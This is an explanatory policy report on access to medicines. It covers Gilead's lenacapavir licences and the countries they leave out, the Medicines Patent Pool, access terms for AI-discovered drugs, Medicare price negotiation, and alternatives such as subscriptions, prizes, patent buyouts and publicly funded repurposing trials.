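In October 2024, Gilead (2024) announced royalty-free licences for six generic makers in India, Pakistan and Egypt to sell its HIV drug lenacapavir in 120 countries, mostly low-income and lower-middle-income ones. It had not yet asked any regulator to approve the drug for HIV prevention. Gilead promised to supply the drug itself at no profit until the generic makers could meet demand, starting with 18 countries that have about 70% of the HIV burden in the licensed countries.

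The licences alone did not set a price. In September 2025, Unitaid, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and a South African research institute agreed a price of $40 per person a year with Dr. Reddy's, one of the six licensees. The Gates Foundation gave another, Hetero, upfront funding and guaranteed a volume of sales, according to the O'Neill Institute (2025). *Generic Lenacapavir HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis could be Produced for $25 Per Person* has since estimated that the price could fall further once makers have firm orders for millions of people.

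In November 2026, the FDA gave tentative approval to Dr. Reddy's generic version of lenacapavir, meaning that it meets the agency's standards but can't be sold in the United States while Gilead's patent lasts. This came 16 months after approval of the original, according to Unitaid's *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention* (2026). Ungar (2026) gives the American list price as $28,218 a year, about 700 times the generic price, in *Approval of a cheap version of HIV-prevention shot lenacapavir raises hopes*.

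Two other owners of long-acting HIV prevention drugs have made similar deals, which Health Policy Watch's *New HIV Frontier* (2026) describes.

| Drug | Owner's route | Countries covered | Generics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenacapavir, an injection every six months | Gilead licensed six makers directly | 120 | First approval in November 2026 |
| Cabotegravir, an injection every two months | ViiV went through the Pool | 90 | ViiV expects them in 2028 |
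| Alimatravir, a monthly pill | Merck licensed seven makers directly | 129 | Phase 3 trials continue until 2027 |

A company's own licence can therefore cover more countries than one through the Pool. When a company signs seems to matter more than whether it licenses directly or through the Pool. Gilead signed its licences before approval, and Merck signed before it knew whether its drug worked. The FDA approved cabotegravir for prevention in late 2021, and its generics will arrive more than six years after the original.

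The Pool's terms can still be better for countries outside the licence. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) points out in *Gilead's Voluntary License on Lenacapavir* (2025) that some Pool licences, and some of Gilead's earlier ones, let generic makers sell in any country where no patent blocks them. Gilead's lenacapavir licence reserves all countries outside it for Gilead, so its licensees may be unable to sell there even where Gilead has no patent. If Brazil issued a compulsory licence, it might have to find a manufacturer that had not signed with Gilead.

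MSF also objects to terms meant to stop the $40 injection from reaching markets where it sells for far more. Makers must put a serial number on every unit, and resellers must report which clinics received it. Gilead has an obvious reason to want this, but the paperwork burdens clinics that treat refugees, and some patients may fear exposure.

### The countries left out

MSF counts 26 middle-income countries and territories outside the lenacapavir licence. Eleven are in Latin America, including Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and the others include China, Malaysia, Türkiye, Algeria and Iran. Ten of the 26 had no lenacapavir patent in force. The Access to Medicine Foundation counts 17 because it looks only at the 113 countries in its index.

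Make Medicines Affordable's *No Borders, No Barriers* cites an estimate by UNAIDS, the United Nations' HIV programme, that more than a quarter of new HIV infections occur in the excluded countries. People in four of these countries, Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, took part in one of the two main trials. Gilead says everyone who took part will keep getting the drug until they can obtain it in their own country, but this does not help the rest of the population.

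Gilead offers these countries tiered pricing, in which a company charges each country a price that reflects what it can pay. This is better for poorer countries than a single world price, since few of them could pay what Americans do. But the company sets the tiers and usually keeps the prices secret, so a government can't tell whether it is getting a fair deal. In July 2026 Brazil's health minister said that Gilead wanted ten times what Indonesia and Thailand were paying. Brazil chose ViiV's cabotegravir instead, at a price it considered acceptable.

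Brazil's choice shows that competition between patented drugs can help a middle-income country when a licence does not. Without a second drug, Brazil would have had to accept Gilead's price, go without, or override the patent.

In September 2026 Gilead agreed to sell lenacapavir through the Pan American Health Organization, which buys medicines for Latin American governments. Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) complains that the announcement gave no price, quantity or delivery date.

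### What a licence does not settle

A licence lets companies make a drug but doesn't require anyone to supply it. People starting lenacapavir need four tablets over the first two days, with their first injections, so that the drug quickly reaches a protective level. They never need the tablets again, so the market for them is small. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) reports that one generic maker doesn't plan to produce them and that another is months away from applying for approval. Gilead told campaigners that supply was now the licensees' responsibility. Clinics could therefore have cheap injections in 2027 but be unable to start new patients on them.

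Buyers also need money. The Clinton Health Access Initiative estimates that 20 million people need preventive HIV drugs. At $40 per person, injections for all of them would cost $800 million a year. Health Policy Watch reports that the United States has stopped paying for prevention among most high-risk groups, such as sex workers and men who have sex with men.

### Cancer drugs, biologics and vaccines

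The Pool has tried to repeat its HIV success with cancer drugs, but so far on a far smaller scale. In 2025 its licensees supplied 1.2 million capsules of nilotinib, a leukaemia drug, to El Salvador, Indonesia and the Philippines. At the usual four capsules a day, this would treat about 820 people for a year.

HIV programmes had simple tests, clinics that could give out the pills, and donors who placed large orders. Cancer has no equivalent of the Global Fund, and doctors need a genetic test to find the patients whom nilotinib can help. Small, uncertain orders give generic makers little reason to enter the market. In *Patent pooling to increase access to essential medicines*, Burrone, Gotham and colleagues (2019) argued for extending the Pool's model to other essential drugs, but a licence can't provide genetic tests or donor funding.

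Biologics and vaccines pose a further problem because a manufacturer may need patents owned by several organisations. Suppose three companies each own one such patent on the drug sold in the poor country above. If each sets the royalty that earns it the most, each will charge $125. The price will rise to $875, and only 12,500 people will get the drug. A pool could charge a single royalty of $125 for all three patents. The price would then fall to $625, and 37,500 people would get the drug. The owners would still receive about $4.7 million in total.

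Versaevel and colleagues modelled the Medicines Patent Pool as a bundle of patents from several owners, and found that the benefit to buyers rises more than proportionally with the number of patents and owners. The Pool has mostly worked as a go-between for single drugs and has only recently moved towards bundling. The model also assumes that every owner joins, and it covers patents but not manufacturing knowledge.

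Covid-19 pills suited the Pool better than vaccines did. Merck and Pfizer licensed their antiviral pills through the Pool in 2021, and any competent generic company could learn to make them. Billette de Villemeur, Dequiedt and Versaevel (2021) point out in *Better than a compromise, a third way* that vaccine manufacturers needed several technologies with different owners. The Pool also helps to run the WHO's project in South Africa, which now supports 15 manufacturers in poorer countries that want to make mRNA vaccines. The project had to do without Moderna's methods.

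### Licences for AI-designed drugs

The leading AI-discovered candidates treat psoriasis, lung fibrosis and severe asthma. Donors seldom pay for such treatments in poorer countries, and lung fibrosis is hard to diagnose without a scanner and a specialist. A licence on the lung fibrosis drug rentosertib would probably work more like the one on nilotinib, a leukaemia drug, than the one on dolutegravir, an HIV drug. Generate's asthma drug is an antibody, so generic makers would need its manufacturing methods as well as a patent licence. AI-designed pills for infections would suit the Medicines Patent Pool much better.

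Many of these drugs also change hands before approval. Once a small AI firm has given a large company exclusive worldwide rights to a drug, it can no longer license that drug to the Pool, which then has to persuade the large company, often years later. The best time to agree on access is when the first licence is negotiated, and the Pool now tries to join negotiations at that stage.

Such a term could exclude a list of poorer countries from the exclusive licence, or require the large company to license the drug to the Pool within a year of its first approval. It would also have to bind later buyers, since a drug can be resold, as zasocitinib was. By the figures above, giving up profits in the poor country costs about 1% of rich-country profits, so it should barely lower the price a start-up gets for its drug. Giving up the middle-income country as well would cost about 20%, and few start-ups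 could insist on a term that costly.

The most relevant official advice is in *AI-enabled Health Innovation and IP* (2026), which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) wrote with two other United Nations agencies, the WHO and the International Telecommunication Union. Its chapter on *Commercialization pathways* suggests that companies license the same technology separately for rich and poor countries. It lists access terms that a licence may include, such as lower prices in poorer countries, royalty-free humanitarian use, the right to license local manufacturers, and help with production. It also recommends the Medicines Patent Pool as a balanced approach.

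These are optional. The guide is mostly about devices and diagnostic software, and says it does not intend to address pharmaceutical policy. Its main drug-discovery example is the British firm BenevolentAI, which gave AstraZeneca exclusive rights in lung fibrosis, heart failure and other diseases. The guide praises the deal for leaving BenevolentAI free to find partners in other diseases, but describes no access terms for poorer countries.

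AI companies and their foundations have so far offered money and tools more readily than promises about price. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. It said the health work would start with open datasets and funding for scientists. This work could lead to new drugs, but it doesn't commit anyone who uses the data to license what they find. OpenAI has talked about taking royalties, and it could promise now to waive them wherever generics sell at close to cost.

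The Gates Foundation has a stricter rule, which AI companies could copy. Organisations it funds must make the resulting products affordable to the people in developing countries who need them most. An AI firm that takes the foundation's money for a tuberculosis project agrees to this before it has a molecule, when it gives up the least by agreeing.

Companies can also share models for diseases that earn them little. MAIP, a free web tool from the European Bioinformatics Institute and its partners, predicts which molecules might stop the malaria parasite. The partners trained separate models on their private data and shared only the models. Companies have less to lose by sharing models for malaria than for cancer, because malaria drugs have no large market in rich countries. Without that market, sales are unlikely to pay for the trials, and a shared model or a free licence does not fund them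 either. Gilead could license lenacapavir cheaply because it expected American sales to repay its costs, but a malaria drug needs another source of money.

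## Can public buyers keep cures affordable and still reward research?

Public health systems pay for a large share of the world's medicines, so they can bargain over prices while leaving patents in place. They can also pay a company a lump sum regardless of how many doses it sells, which lets doctors treat more patients at little extra cost. Both approaches require deciding how large the reward should be.

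### How Medicare sets a price

Until the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, American law barred Medicare from negotiating the prices of drugs its members collect from pharmacies. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, now selects drugs to negotiate each year from those on which the programme spends the most. A small-molecule drug becomes eligible seven years after FDA approval and a biologic after 11, provided nobody is selling a generic or biosimilar. The negotiated price takes effect almost two years after selection.

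If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, CMS could not select it for price negotiation before February 2035, and Medicare would not pay a negotiated price until January 2037. Even with the longest possible extension, the compound patent would expire by March 2041. Medicare could therefore get a lower price about four years before generics arrived, but nearly ten years after launch.

Congress also capped the negotiated price, according to *Key Facts About Medicare Drug Price Negotiation* (2026) by the health policy organisation KFF. The cap is a share of the average price that wholesalers pay for drugs going to non-federal buyers. For a small-molecule drug, that share is 75% until 12 years after approval, 65% from 12 to 16 years, and 40% after that. If Medicare already pays less than this after rebates, the cap is its current net price. A pill for which wholesalers pay $10,000 a year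 could cost Medicare at most $7,500 in its tenth year on the market and $4,000 in its seventeenth.

To decide what to offer below the cap, CMS starts with the price of other treatments for the same disease. It adjusts that price for how well the drug works, then for factors such as the company's production costs and any federal research money it received. It can also offer less if the company has already recovered its research spending. A company that used AI to develop a drug cheaply would recover its spending sooner, so some of AI's savings could reach patients without anyone proving that AI found the drug. But Congress did not say how much weight each factor should have.

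A company that refuses the final offer faces an excise tax of up to 95% of the drug's Medicare sales. It can avoid the tax only by withdrawing its drugs from Medicare and Medicaid. Drug companies say this makes the process price-setting rather than negotiation, which is largely true.

### Results so far

In November 2026, CMS announced its third set of prices, which cover 13 drugs and take effect in 2028. CMS had chosen more, but Pfizer's Xeljanz and the asthma drug Xolair dropped out because copies had reached the market, and a court order has kept out Botox while AbbVie's lawsuit continues.

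CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program* lists a new price of $150 for a month's supply of the diabetes drug Trulicity, down from $965 in 2025. The price of the breast cancer drug Kisqali falls from $15,120 to $8,650. These comparisons exaggerate the savings because the 2025 prices leave out rebates. CMS estimates that, after rebates, the 13 new prices would have saved Medicare $9.2 billion in 2025, or 45%. The saving falls to $5.5 billion, or 33%, after also counting the discounts that companies already had to give under another part of the law. Patients would save about $464 million in 2028.

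Many of the drugs with negotiated Medicare prices are old. Gardner (2026), in *Medicare sets 2028 prices for 13 new drugs under Biden-era law*, reports that Trulicity, the arthritis drug Orencia and the psoriasis drug Cosentyx are near or at the end of their patent protection. Negotiation therefore does little for patients in a drug's first decade. It can also widen coverage, because private insurers that run Medicare drug plans must cover every drug with a negotiated price. KFF found that coverage of the first negotiated drugs improved when their prices took effect in 2026.

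Drugs approved only for rare diseases are exempt from Medicare price negotiation, and since Congress widened the exemption in 2025, it applies however many rare diseases a drug treats. If the FDA later approves the drug for a common disease, the seven- or 11-year wait before negotiation starts only then. The change delayed negotiation for Keytruda and Opdivo, two cancer drugs on which Medicare and its patients spent $7.6 billion in 2023. The Congressional Budget Office expects the wider exemption to cost the government $8.8 billion over ten years. Rentosertib has rare-disease status for lung fibrosis, and if it were approved only for that disease, Medicare could never negotiate its price.

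### The rule for 2029

CMS ran the first three rounds of Medicare drug price negotiation through guidance documents, using a temporary power that is now expiring. On 5 November 2026 it issued a permanent rule for prices in 2029 and later. CMS will select up to 20 more drugs by 1 February 2027 (The Priority Review, *CMS finalizes Medicare drug price negotiation rule for prices effective in 2029*, 2026). The industry has repeatedly challenged the programme in court (Kansteiner, *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA*, 2026).

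The rule closes a loophole. A company could add hyaluronidase, an enzyme that allows a quick injection under the skin, to a drug that nurses give by drip. Under the old guidance, CMS treated the combination as a separate drug, so the company could move patients to it and avoid the negotiated price. CMS will now count both versions as one drug.

For 2029 and 2030, CMS also can't push the price of certain drugs from small biotech companies below a fixed floor. These drugs were exempt from the first three rounds of negotiation (CMS, 2026). AI firms won't benefit from the floor, because none of their drugs will be old enough for negotiation by then.

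### Paying for measured benefit

European governments usually negotiate a drug's price when it launches, and many base the price on how much the drug improves health. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) measures the improvement in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. For many years, NICE generally recommended drugs that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per extra QALY. If a new psoriasis pill gave patients 0.05 more QALYs a year than an older one, a limit of £30,000 would justify paying up to £1,500 more a year for it.

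Germany lets a company set the price of a new drug for the first six months. Meanwhile, a committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers compares the drug with standard treatment, and the insurers then negotiate a price based on the added benefit. A drug with no added benefit generally can't cost more than the treatment it was compared with.

Benefit-based pricing rewards companies for better drugs and discourages small variations on old ones. But it does not pass on savings from cheaper research, because a drug's benefit is the same whether it cost $100 million or $2 billion to develop. It can also leave patients waiting while buyers and companies negotiate. NICE rejected Vertex's cystic fibrosis drug Orkambi in 2016 because of its price, and the English health service didn't reach a deal with the company until October 2019.

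Medicare also considers benefit, but the law forbids it to use QALYs in negotiations, according to KFF. Disability groups have long objected that QALYs value a year of a disabled person's life less. Without them, CMS has to weigh evidence of benefit case by case, which makes its offers harder to predict than NICE's decisions.

### Prices tied to other countries

The Trump administration has tried to tie American drug prices directly to foreign ones, a policy it calls "most favoured nation" pricing. Since September 2025 it has signed deals with many large drug companies, mostly on unpublished terms. These deals can produce lower prices than Medicare's negotiations do. *CMS announces MFPs for 15 drugs* (2025), from the National Community Pharmacists Association, gives Medicare's negotiated price for Ozempic as $274, compared with $245 under Novo Nordisk's deal.

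The administration also planned to make other companies pay Medicare a rebate if they charged more than an international benchmark. The final version, issued in September 2026, covers drugs that doctors administer, for about a quarter of patients in traditional Medicare. *CMS finalizes new drug pricing model* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that CMS will use prices in 19 countries. *The Trump administration's shrinking Medicare drug price experiment* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that rare-disease drugs and drugs selected for negotiation are exempt, and that companies that already have deals should be too. These exemptions are so wide that the plan will have little effect. CMS cut its estimate of the savings from $11.9 billion over five years to $440 million.

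Linking prices also makes cheaper markets less attractive, as it might have done with Xtandi. In the earlier example with three countries, a company earned $475 million a year in the rich country and $101 million in the middle-income one. If it had to charge the same price in both, it could earn at most about $352 million from the two together, less than from the rich country alone, so it would abandon the middle-income country. The 19 countries in the American plan are all fairly rich, but a small one that pays little could face the same problem. Britain has already agreed to pay more, promising in a December 2025 trade deal with the United States to raise NICE's usual limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY.

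### Forecasts of lost drugs

Forecasters disagree widely about how many drugs will go undeveloped because of Medicare's new powers. CBO (2023) estimated that the 2022 law would lead to 13 fewer new drugs over 30 years, about 1% of the total it expected. Vogel (2024) notes that only one of the 13 would be lost in the first decade.

Tomas Philipson, an economist at the University of Chicago, led an analysis predicting that a similar policy would result in 135 fewer drugs by 2039. His National Review article *As Predicted, Patients Are Paying the Price* (2023) assumes that companies lose 15% of their revenue and that research falls nearly in proportion. Fifteen per cent of 45 new drugs a year is 6.75, or 135 over 20 years.

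Forecasters disagree about how much money companies will lose and how much they will cut research in response. The Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of the law, cites CBO's estimate of $237 billion by 2031 and another of $450 billion between 2026 and 2032. It assumes that research falls by 1.5% for each 1% of lost revenue, more than six times the 0.23% that Dubois and colleagues estimated.

The earlier break-even drug, which earns equal profits for 13 years, shows how much the second choice matters. Suppose a third of its profit comes from Medicare, and a negotiated price halves that part from the tenth year. Because the loss comes late, it lowers the value at launch of the drug's profits by only about 3%. If every drug lost that much and approvals would otherwise run at 50 a year, companies would develop about one fewer drug every three years on the lower estimate and more than two fewer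 a year on the higher one. Most drugs will never be selected for negotiation, but companies rely on the few big sellers to pay for the rest.

The low forecasts of lost drugs look closer to the truth. FREOPP's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D* (2025), from a think tank that favours market-based health policy, estimates that the first ten negotiated prices will save $18.6 billion through 2033 and result in 0.62 fewer new drugs. CBO said in 2026 that negotiation and a related limit on price increases had reduced spending by less than it first expected, so companies have probably lost less revenue than expected. Since 2022, companies that depend more on Medicare have not cut their research budgets more than others, though those budgets partly reflect earlier decisions.

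CBO's model has critics. OHE, a British research group founded by the drug industry, argues that the model is still of limited use for policy, even though CBO replaced broad historical averages with a detailed simulation in 2021. Cogan, Heil and Mulligan (2025), in *Medicare Drug Price Regulation*, expect small savings and large losses of new drugs. Philipson, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *The Potentially Larger Than Predicted Impact of the IRA*, argued that early cuts in small-molecule research might exceed CBO's forecast. Gilead partly funded that paper, and Robinson (2026), in *Medicare Announces Price Cuts for 13 Costly Drugs*, reports that the company expects the new Medicare price of its HIV pill Biktarvy to reduce the drug's sales by about $1.5 billion.

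The critics have a stronger point about new uses for existing drugs. Philipson, Ling and Chang (2023) argue in *The Impact of Price Setting at 9 Years on Small Molecule Innovation* that the law weakens the incentive to look for these uses. A company that finishes a trial of a new use seven years after a pill's approval may have only two or three years left to sell the pill at full price.

### Subscriptions

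Under a subscription, a health system pays a fixed fee and gets as much of a drug as it needs. This suits pills that cost little to make, because the company spends almost nothing to supply more.

Suppose a state has 40,000 people with a curable infection and spends $36 million a year on a cure that costs $24,000 a course. The pills cost the company $300 a course to make. The table shows what could happen over five years if the state spent the same amount on a subscription instead.

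| Arrangement | People treated | Total paid | Paid per person | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 a course | 7,500 | $180 million | $24,000 | $178 million |
| Subscription, 5,000 people a year | 25,000 | $180 million | $7,200 | $173 million |
| Subscription, 1,000 people a year | 5,000 | $180 million | $36,000 | $179 million |

When the state finds enough patients, it cures more than three times as many people for the same money, and the company loses only 3% of its profit. If the state finds only 1,000 patients a year, it would have done better to buy 5,000 courses for $120 million. The company earns slightly more when fewer people come forward, so it has no financial reason to help find them. The contract could fix this by tying part of the fee to the number of people cured.

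Louisiana signed a contract like this in 2019 with Asegua, a Gilead subsidiary, to supply hepatitis C treatment to its Medicaid programme and prisons for five years. The state kept its payments close to what it was already spending, about $35 million a year. Treatment rose several-fold soon afterwards, but the state fell well short of its goal of treating 31,000 people, partly because of the pandemic. Washington State signed a similar contract with AbbVie in the same month and saw no clear rise in treatment. The most likely reason for the difference is that Louisiana did more to test people and dropped its restrictions on who could get the pills.

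Australia began earlier, in 2016, with a budget of about A$1 billion over five years for unlimited treatment. It treated around 90,000 people at roughly A$11,000 each. Many had been waiting for the new drugs, so the number treated was highest in the first year and fell steadily after that.

In these deals the buyer and seller negotiate the fee, and competition helped the buyers because several companies sold equally good cures. If only one company made an AI-discovered cure, it could demand a much higher fee. A government can also overpay by signing a long contract just before a rival drug arrives.

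Britain uses subscriptions for the opposite problem, drugs that doctors should use as little as possible. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so the makers sell little. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for an antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt the next year. In 2022 the English health service agreed to pay up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, one from Pfizer and one from Shionogi, however much it used. A later scheme for the whole UK pays up to £20 million a year for each antibiotic, based on a score for its value to patients and the health system.

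Officials set that fee to match Britain's share of the world market, about 3%, so it supports research only if larger countries pay their shares too. American legislators have proposed a bill, the PASTEUR Act, that would offer contracts worth $750 million to $3 billion for a single antibiotic. If most countries wait for others to pay, companies will continue to leave antibiotic research, even if AI can design excellent drugs.

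### Advance purchase commitments

In an advance purchase commitment, funders promise to buy a product before companies have finished developing it or built the factories. The best-known case is the pneumococcal vaccine, for which five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Companies that joined could sell early doses to poor countries for $7, of which the fund paid $3.50. In return, they had to keep supplying the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose.

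At that rate the fund could subsidise about 430 million doses. GSK and Pfizer supplied nearly all the vaccine in the first decade, and more than 150 million children received it. India's Serum Institute joined in 2020 with a vaccine at $2 a dose.

The donors set the subsidy with advice from economists, who had to guess the companies' costs. If they had offered too little, companies would not have built enough capacity. Médecins Sans Frontières thought they had offered too much, since GSK and Pfizer were already developing their vaccines for rich countries. The commitment probably paid for factories and lower prices more than for research, and it is weak evidence of whether a promised subsidy can get companies to start a new research project.

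A purchase commitment for a tuberculosis or malaria drug would have to cover the full cost of developing it, because the drug has no lucrative market. By DiMasi's average development cost, a company would need about $2.6 billion in profit, valued at launch, or about $2 billion if AI halved the cost of early work. AI could therefore make the commitment cheaper for donors, but the company would also have to believe that they will still pay ten years later.

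### Prizes and patent buyouts

A prize pays the developer for success, and generic makers can sell the drug at close to cost from the first day. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an American prize fund worth 0.55% of national output each year, now more than $160 billion. Congress would set the size of the fund, and a board would divide it among new drugs according to how much they improved health.

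The philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis suggested a smaller, voluntary version called the Health Impact Fund, which would pay out about $6 billion a year. A company that joined would sell its drug at cost worldwide and receive a share of the fund for ten years. A drug that produced 2% of the health gains would earn $120 million a year.

Measuring those gains would be difficult, and companies would argue that their drugs deserved more credit. A fixed fund also pays less per drug as more drugs join. If AI doubled the number of equally good drugs, the same drug would earn $60 million, so companies would need to predict their rivals' success as well as their own.

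In a patent buyout, a government buys the patent and lets anyone make the drug. In 1998, the economist Michael Kremer proposed using an auction to set the price. Companies would bid for the patent, and the government would usually pay the owner the winning bid plus a premium, then release the patent. In a small share of cases, chosen at random, the winning bidder would have to buy the patent, which would discourage careless bids.

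The drug in the earlier royalty example earns its owner $475 million a year in a rich country. If this lasted 13 years, the patent would be worth about $3.3 billion to a company that wanted a 10.5% return. A government that borrowed at 3% would value saving the same amount each year at about $5.1 billion. It could therefore buy the patent, save money in the long run and double the number of patients treated each year.

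The main risk is that the government pays for years of monopoly that would never have happened. If a better drug replaced this one after five years, the patent would have been worth only $1.8 billion, and AI makes quick rivals more likely. The owner could also ask a friendly company to bid high. Takeda paid $4 billion for zasocitinib before the drug had finished its trials, so a government that matched the offer would also have had to run Phase 3 itself.

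### New uses for old drugs

Some of the cheapest cures may be drugs already on sale. Every Cure, an American non-profit, uses AI to compare about 4,000 approved drugs with some 18,000 diseases, or more than 70 million pairs. One of its founders, David Fajgenbaum, is a doctor with Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder, who has stayed in remission on a drug first approved for kidney transplant patients. In 2024 ARPA-H agreed to give Every Cure more than $48 million to build the system.

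A strong computer prediction is only a reason to run a trial. An article on the legal website Mondaq notes that many drugs that computers suggested for COVID-19 failed in patients, and calls validation the main bottleneck. Companies seldom pay for validation, the article explains, because they can patent only the drug's new use, and that patent may fail if only a computer prediction supports it.

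Even a valid patent on a new use is hard to enforce when the drug is generic. Doctors can prescribe any maker's version and pharmacists can dispense the cheapest, usually without knowing which disease the patient has. Suppose a $30 million trial showed that a generic pill also treats a second disease, which 100,000 people have. If the company that paid for the trial sold the pill to a fifth of them and made $5 a year from each, it would earn $100,000 a year and need 300 years to recover the cost. If all 100,000 patients gained a tenth of a year of healthy life annually, the benefit would be worth $1 billion a year at $100,000 per healthy year.

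During the COVID-19 pandemic, trials of existing drugs had both private and public sponsors. In early 2020, BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment. Eli Lilly, which still had exclusive rights to the drug in the United States, ran a large trial and won FDA approval for the new use in 2022. No company had exclusive rights to dexamethasone, a steroid from the 1950s. The British government paid for the RECOVERY trial, which found in June 2020 that the steroid cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%. The same trial showed that hydroxychloroquine, another old drug, did not reduce deaths.

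Public funding of trials fits these drugs best. Price negotiation and subscriptions can't help when the pill is already cheap, and there is usually no useful patent to buy. A prize could work, but if one trial in five succeeded, the prize for a $30 million trial would have to exceed $150 million to cover the failures and the risk. Few non-profit organisations could afford four failed trials before winning one. A government could pay for five trials directly for about $150 million, without having to compensate anyone for the risk. The RECOVERY trial also kept costs down by testing several drugs at once and using hospitals' routine records.

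The funder would set its budget by comparing each trial's cost with the health it might bring. It might trust the software's ranking too much, but could limit that risk by starting with small trials and requiring publication of all results, including failures. The published results would also improve the models.

Someone also has to ask the regulator to add the new use to the drug's label, since many doctors hesitate to prescribe a drug for an unlisted use. The English health service found a generic maker, Accord, willing to do this without profit for anastrozole, an old breast cancer pill that can also prevent the disease. British regulators approved the new use in November 2023, ten years after a large trial showed that it worked.
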